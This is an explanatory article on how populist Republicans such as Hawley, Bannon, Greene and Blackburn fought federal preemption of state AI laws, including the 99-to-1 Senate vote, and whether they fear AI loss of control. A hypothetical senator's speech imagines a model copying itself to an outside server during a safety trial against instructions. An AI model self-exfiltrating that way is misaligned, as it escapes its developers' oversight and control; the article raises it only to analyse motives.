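# Populist Republicans and frontier AI risk: Hawley, Bannon, Greene and the fight over federal preemption

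## Who are the populist Republicans, and what would make them allies on frontier AI risk?

The populist right is the wing of the Republican Party, along with allied activists and broadcasters, that pits ordinary workers, families and religious believers against corporate and political elites, including technology companies. Since 2025, some of its best-known figures have fought the Trump administration's policy of developing AI fast and regulating it lightly. This has put them on the same side as researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced AI could escape human control, but it is much less clear whether they share that fear. A senator may vote to restrain an AI company because he thinks its product could become uncontrollable or because he dislikes its owners, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

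*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that changes as models improve, laws usually set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model or on the developer's revenue. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. This can happen without anyone intending harm, unlike a criminal using a chatbot to write malware or a company knowingly selling a dangerous product. Some of the people who build these systems raise the possibility themselves. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that humanity may lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

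*Federal preemption* means that a federal rule displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state law by writing a national standard or by simply forbidding the states to act. The 2025 proposal that all sides call "the moratorium" would have forbidden states to enforce their own AI laws for ten years, without setting a national standard. It was so broad that even people with no opinion about frontier AI had a reason to oppose it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected because it would have undone a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed, as Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. She also told Woolf that she wanted Texas to stay a "light touch regulation state".

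### Hawley, Bannon, Greene and Blackburn

Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, is the legislator of the group. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes him as a leading Republican voice against AI and data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that wants AI safeguards, says Hawley was among the first lawmakers to publicly oppose the moratorium. Hawley regularly works with Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. In February 2026 they introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centres find their own power supply so that households don't pay for it. That November Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a nationwide pause on data centres.

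Steve Bannon, once Trump's White House chief strategist, holds no office, but he uses the audience of his show *War Room* to put pressure on Republicans who do. In an interview for NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he asked for immediate executive action on AI while Congress works on longer-term legislation, and perhaps later a body like the Atomic Energy Commission. He wants American AI development to be slower and more regulated, but not halted. He would cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

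Marjorie Taylor Greene represented a Georgia district in the House from January 2021 until she resigned in January 2026. She voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium, then told reporters she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no, citing states' rights. Since leaving Congress, she has supported Humans First, a campaign group led by the conservative activist Amy Kremer that organised a national day of protest against data centres in July 2026, according to The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement*.

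Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, is harder to place because she was briefly on both sides in the summer of 2025. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and added some exemptions. Bannon and others complained furiously to her office. After the compromise collapsed, Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell introduced the amendment that removed the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. In November 2026, after nearly eight years in the Senate and 16 in the House, Blackburn was elected governor of Tennessee, as Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026) reported. She plans to keep her Senate seat until she takes office as governor, which lets her choose her temporary successor, according to WKNO's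 *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect* (2026).

By the end of 2026, Greene was out of Congress, Blackburn was on her way out, and Hawley was about to enter the minority. Democrats won both chambers that November, taking 56 of 100 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). What Republican sceptics want still matters, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and even a united Democratic majority would need at least four Republicans.

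### The split in Trump's coalition

Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. His approach appealed to the tech right, a group of Trump-aligned investors, executives and officials who favour fast development and light regulation. Woolf puts Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel in this camp, with Cruz as their ally in the Senate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, represented their views in the White House as Trump's adviser on AI. Bannon, Greene, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and much of the movement that had elected Trump opposed them.

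By the time the moratorium reached the Senate, the populists already had a list of grievances against the tech right that were unrelated to what an AI system might do. Before the inauguration, the activist Laura Loomer was attacking the choice of Sriram Krishnan as a White House adviser on AI, and the visas that technology companies use to hire foreign engineers have remained a point of conflict since. This history is some evidence against reading the populists as converts to AI safety. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it represented Big Tech, whose interests clashed with those of the base.

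Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent, counted four coalitions, rather than two, competing for Trump's attention in a January 2026 interview on Bannon's show, summarised in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026). She set the tech accelerationists against three others: a populist coalition worried about jobs and manufacturing, a national security coalition worried about China, and a pro-family coalition worried about chatbots, suicides and deepfake pornography. She did not list loss of control as any coalition's main concern. This is one reporter's sketch from one broadcast, but she is sympathetic to the accelerationists' opponents and was speaking on one of their own shows.

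Some conservatives outside Silicon Valley also side with the tech right on principle. After Hawley called for a pause on data centres, Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) accused Republicans like him of giving up long-term growth for short-term popularity.

### Why the alliance looked unlikely

Arguments about losing control of AI had come mostly from researchers, and from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members concluded that preventing existential risks (pandemics, nuclear war, rogue AI) should take priority over more immediate causes. Much of their money came from technology fortunes, including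 those of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Opponents called these researchers and donors "doomers", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Populist Republicans were unlikely allies on frontier AI risk. Tech billionaires had paid for the cause, yet its recruits included a broadcaster who rails against tech billionaires. The Republican Party has long presented itself as the party of growth and light regulation, which sits uneasily with demands to slow an industry down. The populists also had to defy a president whom most of them had spent years defending. Woolf notes that people more or less expected opposition from the left in 2025 but were surprised by the strength of the pushback across Trump's own movement.

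Perhaps it shouldn't have, or not as much. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on *War Room*, had already written a book against transhumanism, the idea of using technology to move beyond human limits, and Bannon wrote its foreword. Ordinary voters could also distrust AI without having heard of effective altruism. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss rather than extinction. If he's right, populist politicians could draw on widespread public unease about AI, but little of it concerned loss of control.

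### Three meanings of "ally"

People who talk about this alliance tend to slide between three claims, which need separate evidence.

- **Voting the same way.** Progressive Democrats, union leaders, religious conservatives and Bannon all wanted the moratorium gone, and they needed to agree on nothing else.
- **Wanting the same policy.** Hawley's pause on data centres resembles a bill that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. But their bill would pause new construction while lawmakers work on AI regulation. Hawley's spokesperson said he wanted a pause until Congress guarantees that rates won't rise, in a *Washington Examiner* report on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. A deal on electricity bills would satisfy Hawley's condition and leave every question about AI models where it was.
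- **Holding the same reason.** On September 15, 2026 Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, an event that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group, organised in Washington. Each warned that AI carries potentially catastrophic risks and that the companies have gathered too much power, according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*.

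The reasons Sanders and Bannon gave overlapped much more than their remedies. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Sanders was also about to introduce a bill against developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the AI industry from China before turning to regulation at home. He also preferred that Trump issue an order rather than wait a long time for Congress.

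A coalition can block a bill if its members vote the same way, but to pass one they also have to agree on a text. Sharing a reason matters most later, when AI companies offer a concession and each member has to decide whether it is enough.

### A test for the objection

One way to tell a fear of the technology from a dislike of the industry is to ask whether a person's objection to AI would remain if the developer were honest, faced real competition, and were American. If it would, the objection is to the technology; otherwise, it is to the industry.

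The honesty condition removes the complaint that companies lie about harms or hide them. The competition condition removes the complaint about monopoly, along with Bannon's suspicion that the big laboratories want rules as a "moat" against smaller rivals. Specifying an American developer removes the complaint about China. The remaining concern is the harm that a decent American company could still do to people by building the technology.

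People can hold one kind of objection without the other. Roger McNamee, an investor and a fierce critic of the AI companies, told Woolf that there is "no way to get to existential risks" from software that applies statistics to stored data. He regards talk of AI doom as part of the sales pitch, and thinks AI could lead to catastrophe only through mass unemployment and revolution. Wang is nearly the opposite, since he runs AI at one of the largest companies in the field and says that humanity could lose control of the technology.

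Several other motives lead to the same votes, and some of them also pass the test, so passing it doesn't by itself show a fear of losing control. Fear for jobs passes because an honest American firm with a dozen rivals would still sell software that replaces workers. The religious objection passes too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, described it to Woolf as a belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. People who believe this would object even to a superintelligence that obeyed every instruction. An objection that passes the test therefore shows a fear of losing control only if it depends on the AI doing something its developer can't stop.

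Copyright mostly fails the test, since an honest developer would pay for the books and songs it trains on. Worry about Chinese AI fails by definition. Child safety is mixed. Much of it is anger at companies that carelessly put a product in front of children, but a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager despite its developer's efforts to prevent this is arguably already a small failure of control. States' rights falls outside the test because it is a view about who should make the law. Greene wrote that states must keep the right to legislate on "AI and anything else", so her argument is not specific to AI.

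Politicians usually have several of these motives at once, and they choose which ones to state publicly. The test therefore works better on a series of votes, bills and speeches than on a single quote.

A senator's vote against federal preemption doesn't by itself show whether she is worried about losing control of AI. She might tell three stories in her speech against the bill. In the first, a company hid evidence that its chatbot had harmed teenagers. In the second, the company's newest model copied itself to an outside server during a safety trial, against its instructions, and the engineers noticed a week later. In the third, a call centre in her state replaced 400 people with the company's software. If the company instead published all its findings, had plenty of competitors and was based in Ohio, the first complaint would disappear but the other two would remain. Of those two, only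 the runaway copy involves a loss of control, which can happen to honest engineers too. The call centre's software did exactly what its buyer wanted. Her vote is equally consistent with all three concerns. But if next year's bill still overrides state law, adds a disclosure rule for chatbots and money for laid-off workers, and wins her support, the runaway copy was probably never her reason for opposing preemption.

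## How did the ban on state AI laws lose 99 to 1, and what does the vote show?

At 4:24 a.m. on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. A day earlier, the moratorium's supporters had good reason to think they had won. Only a handful of the 53 Republican senators had spoken against it, and the most prominent of them, Marsha Blackburn, had just agreed to a compromise. More than 40 Republicans voted to remove a measure they had never publicly opposed, so the total is weak evidence of how many senators objected to the moratorium and even weaker evidence of their reasons.

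### From a ban to a condition on federal money

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The House Energy and Commerce Committee then wrote the moratorium into its part of the budget bill, and the House passed the bill.

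Supporters said a pause would spare companies a patchwork of state laws while Congress wrote a single national one, and that the patchwork would help China. Microsoft and Meta treated the measure as a top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, criticised the moratorium in the *New York Times*, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* relayed reports that Anthropic's lobbying had annoyed the White House.

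The House text was a plain ban, which was a problem in the Senate, where Republicans were using budget reconciliation. A reconciliation bill is exempt from the filibuster, so it can pass with 50 votes and the vice president's. But the Byrd Rule lets any senator object to a provision that is not mainly about the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. A ban on state laws neither raises nor spends money, so Cruz had to tie it to funding.

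Cruz's first version would have required states to observe the moratorium to keep receiving federal broadband funding. The last version applied that condition only to a $500 million fund for deploying AI, according to The Washington Times (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said a loophole still endangered all $42 billion of the government's broadband money, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. The parliamentarian concluded that Cruz's proposal complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy.

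This got the moratorium past the budget rules, but it also gave senators a new reason to dislike it. A Republican with no views on AI might have to explain to a rural county why it could lose an internet connection because of a state law on deepfakes. Axios (2025) gave two reasons for Republican opposition in the Senate, neither related to the risks of frontier models: some senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk.

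### The five-year deal

In the last week of June, The Texas Tribune listed four Republicans as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn set out her objections in a letter to the majority leader, John Thune, which Hawley also signed. Hawley promised Steve Bannon's audience that if he couldn't get the moratorium out of this bill, he would introduce another bill to remove it.

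That same week, Blackburn privately sent Cruz a compromise proposal for a shorter pause that would spare certain state laws, according to Axios (2025). The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that she proposed a two-year pause and that Cruz dismissed the proposal.

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz settled on five years. States that wanted a share of the $500 million would stop enforcing most AI laws for that period, but they could keep rules on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices, and the use of a person's voice or likeness. The last exception was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's country music industry had championed and which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn had another incentive, because she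 thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Opponents immediately pointed out that this condition could cancel the exemption. A law against cloning singers' voices falls almost entirely on voice-cloning software, so a company could argue in court that the burden was disproportionate. More than 130 organisations made this argument in a joint statement, which Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee published in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even the ELVIS Act would lose its exemption. Their reading is plausible, but these groups wanted the deal to fail, and no court ever ruled on the wording.

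### June 30 and the overnight votes

Once debate on a reconciliation bill ends, senators can offer as many amendments as they like and force a vote on each, a process called a vote-a-rama. This one began at about 9:30 on Monday morning and ended shortly after noon on Tuesday. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) numbers the recorded votes from 330 to 372. In most of them, Democrats proposed a change and Republicans rejected it, almost exactly along party lines. An amendment to strike the moratorium needed only a simple majority, so the deal would survive only if Cruz could keep nearly all Republicans behind it overnight.

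Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* gives an hour-by-hour account. At 8 a.m. on Monday Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who thought the compromise was worse than the original, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. By 2 p.m. technology lobbyists were hearing that Blackburn might switch. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she had switched, although a Republican aide was still telling reporters otherwise. Blackburn confirmed it at 8 p.m., and an hour later she filed an amendment to remove the whole provision, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, then signed on.

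Blackburn explained her objection in a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025): "This provision could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. So she objected to overriding state laws without a federal replacement, not to preemption itself.

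Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). He said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Cruz blamed outside interests for its collapse, withdrew it, and urged the Senate to adopt Blackburn's amendment. Voting started at 4:09 and lasted 15 minutes.

### Who moved Blackburn?

Bannon and Davis claim the most credit for the defeat. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, and Bannon said that he had called Blackburn that morning to tell her she didn't have to compromise. Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists also gave the two men all the credit. The lobbyists' account carries some weight because they had just lost to Bannon and Davis, but they may also have found it easier to blame an angry radio audience than a badly drafted amendment. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute,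 which had opposed the moratorium, endorsed the two men's version too, but he then sent Nguyen a link to an episode of *War Room*, so his view may not have been independent of theirs.

Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. The best evidence that he did is that he announced her decision two hours before she did. This shows that he was in touch with her, but not that he changed her mind.

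Davis also said he had urged Trump's advisers to keep the president quiet. Supporters of the moratorium expected Trump to endorse the compromise publicly at 1 a.m., which would have made it much harder for Republicans to vote against it, but he never did. Davis's story would explain Trump's silence, but the only evidence for it is his own account.

The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation explained the collapse without mentioning Bannon. Its article, *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*, reported that Blackburn backed out after an outcry from child-safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans, who warned that the exemptions would not protect children or people's identities. This account fits Blackburn's own words better. She called the language unacceptable "to those who need these protections the most", the same complaint the child-safety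 groups had made. Parents whose children had died after online harms, including Megan Garcia, had written to lawmakers the week before. Garcia is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

AI safety groups supplied some of the legal argument. On Sunday night LawAI, a research group, published an analysis finding that the compromise might not do what Blackburn wanted. On Monday several advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders. Transformer, which is sympathetic to these groups, suggests that Blackburn may not have changed her mind without LawAI and two campaign groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode. But nobody has produced a message or record of a meeting showing that the analysis reached her. On the last day, the groups argued that the deal would gut state protections for children and artists, and that argument matters more here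 than whether it worked.

Officials in Republican states had been pressing for longer. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a letter from 17 Republican governors, a majority of the party's total. About 40 state attorneys general also objected (Blackburn counted 37). The most important was probably Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, Blackburn's state. He had joined her and Cantwell on June 18 for an online discussion of the moratorium's dangers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Two days before the deal, he wrote that Cruz's revisions were still too broad. After the vote, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) carried a statement from him about checking what might be "the most powerful corporations in human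 history". This is good evidence that he and Blackburn were working together, but she already had his objections when she signed the deal, so they can't be the whole reason she left it.

The evidence is thinner for musicians. Their interests shaped the exemptions, and Blackburn spoke on the Senate floor about states protecting entertainers. But Brown and O'Brien connect the music industry to the fight only through the ELVIS Act, not through any lobbying in the final days.

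Blackburn probably backed out because of both the legal complaint and the pressure. The flaw in the exemptions gave her a reason that fit what she had wanted all along, and the calls from Bannon's audience showed her that Trump's supporters wouldn't punish her for it. Both reached her within about a day, so nobody outside her office can say whether either one alone would have been enough.

### How many Republicans opposed the moratorium?

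Cruz's vote is the clearest sign that the 99 votes overstate opposition to the moratorium. He wrote the Senate version, defended it minutes before the vote, and then voted to strike it. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, a senator gained nothing by voting to keep it and would have had to defend that vote to his governor, his attorney general and the parents of harmed children.

The Senate has a 99-to-1 count only because Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote when Cruz proposed a voice vote, in which the clerk records no names. The Senate adopted two other amendments by voice vote the same night, one on unemployment payments to millionaires and one on Medicaid eligibility checks. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, citing The Hill, reports that Cruz admitted to the Senate that plenty of senators would rather have avoided a vote.

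Senators' public positions before the vote give a more useful count. Besides Collins and the four senators reported by The Texas Tribune, John Cornyn of Texas had voiced doubts about the moratorium, and News From The States reported that Jerry Moran of Kansas would probably vote against it.

| Republican senator | Evidence of opposition | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Wrote the amendment, after accepting and then leaving the compromise | Firm |
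| Josh Hawley | Signed Blackburn's letter and promised to strip the provision | Firm |
| Rand Paul | Told The Texas Tribune that he would support an amendment | Firm |
| Ron Johnson | Among The Texas Tribune's "most ardent opponents" | Firm |
| Susan Collins | Cosponsored the amendment on June 30 | Firm, but late |
| Jerry Moran | News From The States expected him to vote against the moratorium | Probable |
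| John Cornyn | "Concerned" about the effect on a new Texas law, but also reluctant to regulate AI federally | Weak |

That makes at least five Republican opponents and perhaps seven. If all 47 Democrats had joined them in a contested vote, 52 to 54 senators would have opposed the moratorium. The number could have been higher, since some Republicans may have disliked the moratorium and said nothing. They had reason to be careful, because Trump had just helped drive Thom Tillis of North Carolina into retirement for criticising the budget bill.

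By the same count, the compromise could have survived if Blackburn had stayed, but it probably would not have "passed easily," as Cruz claimed. Without her, the Democrats plus Hawley, Paul and Johnson made 50 votes against it. They needed one more Republican, because a tie would have failed, as three other amendments did that night. Moran and Collins were both possibilities, although the softer version might have satisfied either of them, and Collins signed on only after Blackburn had changed sides.

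Tillis was the only senator to vote for keeping the moratorium, and neither Brown and O'Brien nor the Daily Caller News Foundation reported his reason. He opposed the budget bill as a whole, and he had said on Sunday that retiring gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes". It is doubtful that he was voting against every amendment on principle, as some observers supposed, because the press gallery's log shows that a few hours earlier every Republican, including Tillis, had voted for a motion to keep alive an amendment by John Kennedy of Louisiana. It would still be rash to conclude from this vote that he was committed to preemption.

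### Did any senator mention loss of control?

Brown and O'Brien, Nguyen, The Texas Tribune, and Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* together quote Blackburn, Cruz, Cantwell, Hawley and Cornyn on the moratorium, but quote none of them on loss of control. This suggests that loss of control was not a prominent argument, though someone may have raised it in the chamber without being reported. Merkley (2025), in *AI Civil Rights Act*, a floor speech of June 3, complained that the House had offered no plan to address the technology's "risk", but Merkley is a Democrat, and the word covers much more than loss of control.

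Blackburn set out her position at greatest length a week after the vote, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025). Her examples of AI's "unintended consequences and harms" were copyright infringement, copied voices and faces, and AI-generated sexual abuse material, all of which involve a person or company using AI to wrong somebody. She also praised a North Dakota law against stalking people with AI-powered robots and drones. Her phrase could also cover an AI system its makers can't stop, but she gave no example of that kind.

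Skrmetti came a little closer to raising frontier risk when he worried that the moratorium would leave Tennessee unable to meet "as-yet unknown future challenges from AI". That phrase could cover an uncontrollable model, but it is broad enough to cover almost any other problem with AI.

The people who did bring up runaway AI were outside the Senate. The Alliance for Secure AI, Brendan Steinhauser's group, prepared advertisements for conservative viewers in Washington that recalled earlier warnings by conservative politicians about AI becoming superhuman and "going rogue". One of those politicians was Cruz, who still wanted to suspend state AI laws for ten years.

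Blackburn's motives are clearer from the abandoned deal than from the roll call. For about a day she supported a five-year pause that was supposed to protect state laws on children, artists and fraud but left other AI laws exposed. A state law requiring safety tests for frontier models would have had no specific exemption. She withdrew when it appeared that the laws she cared about weren't protected either. A senator whose main fear was losing control of AI would have had little reason to support the deal, unless she expected the moratorium to pass anyway and thought five years was better than ten.

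Based on this, Transformer bet that a moratorium covering only state laws on extreme risks would have passed. Its example of such a law was SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. The bet is plausible, because parents, the music industry and most child-safety groups would have had no reason to oppose a moratorium that narrow. It would still have faced opposition from governors who objected to losing powers to Washington and senators who didn't want broadband money tied to anything. But the evidence from June 2025 does not identify five Republican senators who would have voted against it out of concern about frontier AI.

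Hawley and Paul never accepted the compromise, even with its exemption for laws protecting children and singers, so Blackburn's bargain is not evidence of their motives. We would expect a senator who feared frontier AI to reject it, but we would equally expect that of one who distrusted the companies or thought states should decide the matter.

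## Why did Greene and Bannon fight federal preemption?

Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the moratorium before she fought it. The Washington Examiner reported that the House passed the budget bill by one vote in May 2025, so a no vote from her would have defeated it. On June 3 she wrote on X that she hadn't known about the AI section, which took up parts of pages 278 and 279 of a bill more than 1,000 pages long. A Democratic congressman and a conservative commentator both replied that she should have read the bill. Greene told Fox News that she should have been able to trust Republicans not to destroy federalism.

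Over the next few days Greene gave several reasons for opposing the section. These reasons would lead her to different positions on a federal AI law, though they sound alike when she runs them together.

### Federalism and the unknown

Greene's first complaint was that the moratorium violated states' rights. On June 5 she presided over a House hearing on AI and called the moratorium "a pause for 10 years in federalism", according to MeriTalk. This argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, and would apply equally to a federal ban on state speed limits.

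Greene's second argument, in the same post, was that nobody knows what AI will be able to do a decade from now, which made it potentially dangerous to tie the states' hands. She went further the next day in an interview for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, quotes her as saying that AI's creators "don't know if AI will kill us all". The main accounts of the Senate fight don't quote any senator coming as close to a fear of losing control of AI. Her worry applies even if the developer is honest and American, because such a developer would know no more than anyone else about what AI will do in 2035.

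Ignorance about the future is a reason for some government to stay free to act, but that government could be Georgia's or Washington's. The experts at Greene's hearing generally agreed that a patchwork of state laws could limit innovation, and they said they couldn't predict what rules AI would need in a decade. Someone who accepts both points might well want a federal agency with broad powers and no state laws.

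Fear of extinction probably didn't matter very much to Greene. In the same Daily Signal interview, she tried to reassure supporters of the moratorium by predicting that most states would have "very few laws or regulations", because governors want AI jobs. That is a reasonable answer for a defender of federalism, but a strange one for somebody who thinks the technology might kill everyone, since a model that escapes from a lightly regulated state is just as dangerous to people in a strict one.

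Her best-known line is weaker evidence still. Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that using eminent domain against landowners "to link the future Skynet" was "not very Republican". Her complaint was that the government might use eminent domain, its power to take private land for public use, to build AI infrastructure. The quote is easy to read as a warning about runaway machines because Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The reference does show what she thinks of AI, but her objection to taking the land would also apply to a pipeline.

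Greene warned that AI could leave her district, which depended on manufacturing and had 2.8 percent unemployment, with one of the highest unemployment rates in the country. She told the hearing that people would go hungry if Georgia could not pass laws to protect their jobs. She also described herself as "pro-humanity" and against "trans-humanity", which suggests some sympathy with the religious and cultural objections of Bannon's circle.

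In July 2025 Trump published an AI Action Plan and signed orders to speed up the building of data centres. Greene publicly broke with him, saying that withholding federal money from states that regulate AI was "an absolute threat to federalism", as The Daily Beast's *Marjorie Taylor Greene splits with Trump* reported. She also complained of too few guardrails and listed human lives among the things she wanted to protect, but the rest of her list was state rights, jobs, human rights, the environment and water. Her argument about unknown capabilities was real, but she kept returning to federalism and jobs when she had a new policy to oppose.

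### Bannon, Davis and "AI amnesty"

Steve Bannon objected mostly to what the moratorium would give tech companies. Woolf recounts that on the night the compromise collapsed, Bannon told the *Wall Street Journal*, "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade". He and the lawyer Mike Davis called the measure a "clear giveaway to tech giants", according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

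Davis, who runs the conservative advocacy group the Article III Project, did much to shape the campaign's language. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reported that he urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". "Amnesty" was a clever choice because it implies that the companies have already done something wrong, and Republican voters know the word from decades of argument about immigration. It also overstates what the moratorium would have done. Speaker Mike Johnson pointed out to the Daily Signal that states would have kept their criminal laws and laws of general application, so a state could still have prosecuted a fraud committed with a chatbot. But states would have lost the power to enforce rules written specifically for AI, when Congress had no rules to replace them.

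Davis says he also texted Trump to recommend neutrality, against pressure from David Sacks, Ted Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Unlike most of the moratorium's other opponents, Davis could reach both the president and his voters.

Davis's anger at the industry went well beyond preemption. In an interview quoted by RedState (2025), he attacked AI companies for training their models on books and other works without paying, and said, "We don't have to steal content to compete with China". But copyright is federal law, so a ban on state AI laws would not have changed an author's copyright claim against OpenAI or Meta. His complaint about copying therefore explains why he distrusted the companies, but does little to explain why states should regulate them.

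Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries a great deal about AI catastrophe, was glad to see the moratorium go. But in *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, published in July 2025, he judged that the opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". That looks right for the public case Bannon and Davis made in June 2025. Bannon has since spoken about superintelligence, but the subject came up much less in the arguments over preemption.

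### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, using the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes one every year, so it is an attractive place to put provisions that might fail alone. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort to add a provision preempting some state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). They particularly wanted to head off new rules in New York and California.

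The populists kept opposing federal preemption even after Trump broke his silence and publicly backed it. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reported that Bannon attacked the plan on *War Room* and that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called slipping it into the defence bill "an insult to voters". Greene repeated that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws.

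It is harder to credit Bannon with this defeat than with the one in July. The budget bill had needed only Republican votes, but Republicans and Democrats on the Armed Services Committees had to agree on the defence bill's language, according to The Verge. The Daily Signal wrote that Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, was reportedly sceptical too. A draft executive order leaked during the negotiations, and critics saw it as an attempt to concentrate power under Sacks. In the first week of December, Scalise said the defence bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption and that Republicans would look for other routes. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the measure, but Democrats'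 votes alone would have given that coalition leverage.

Joe Allen, Bannon's colleague on *War Room*, warned that handing AI to technology companies and "an ineffective Congress" would be a disaster for Trump, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, reviving the threat that had troubled rural-state senators in June.

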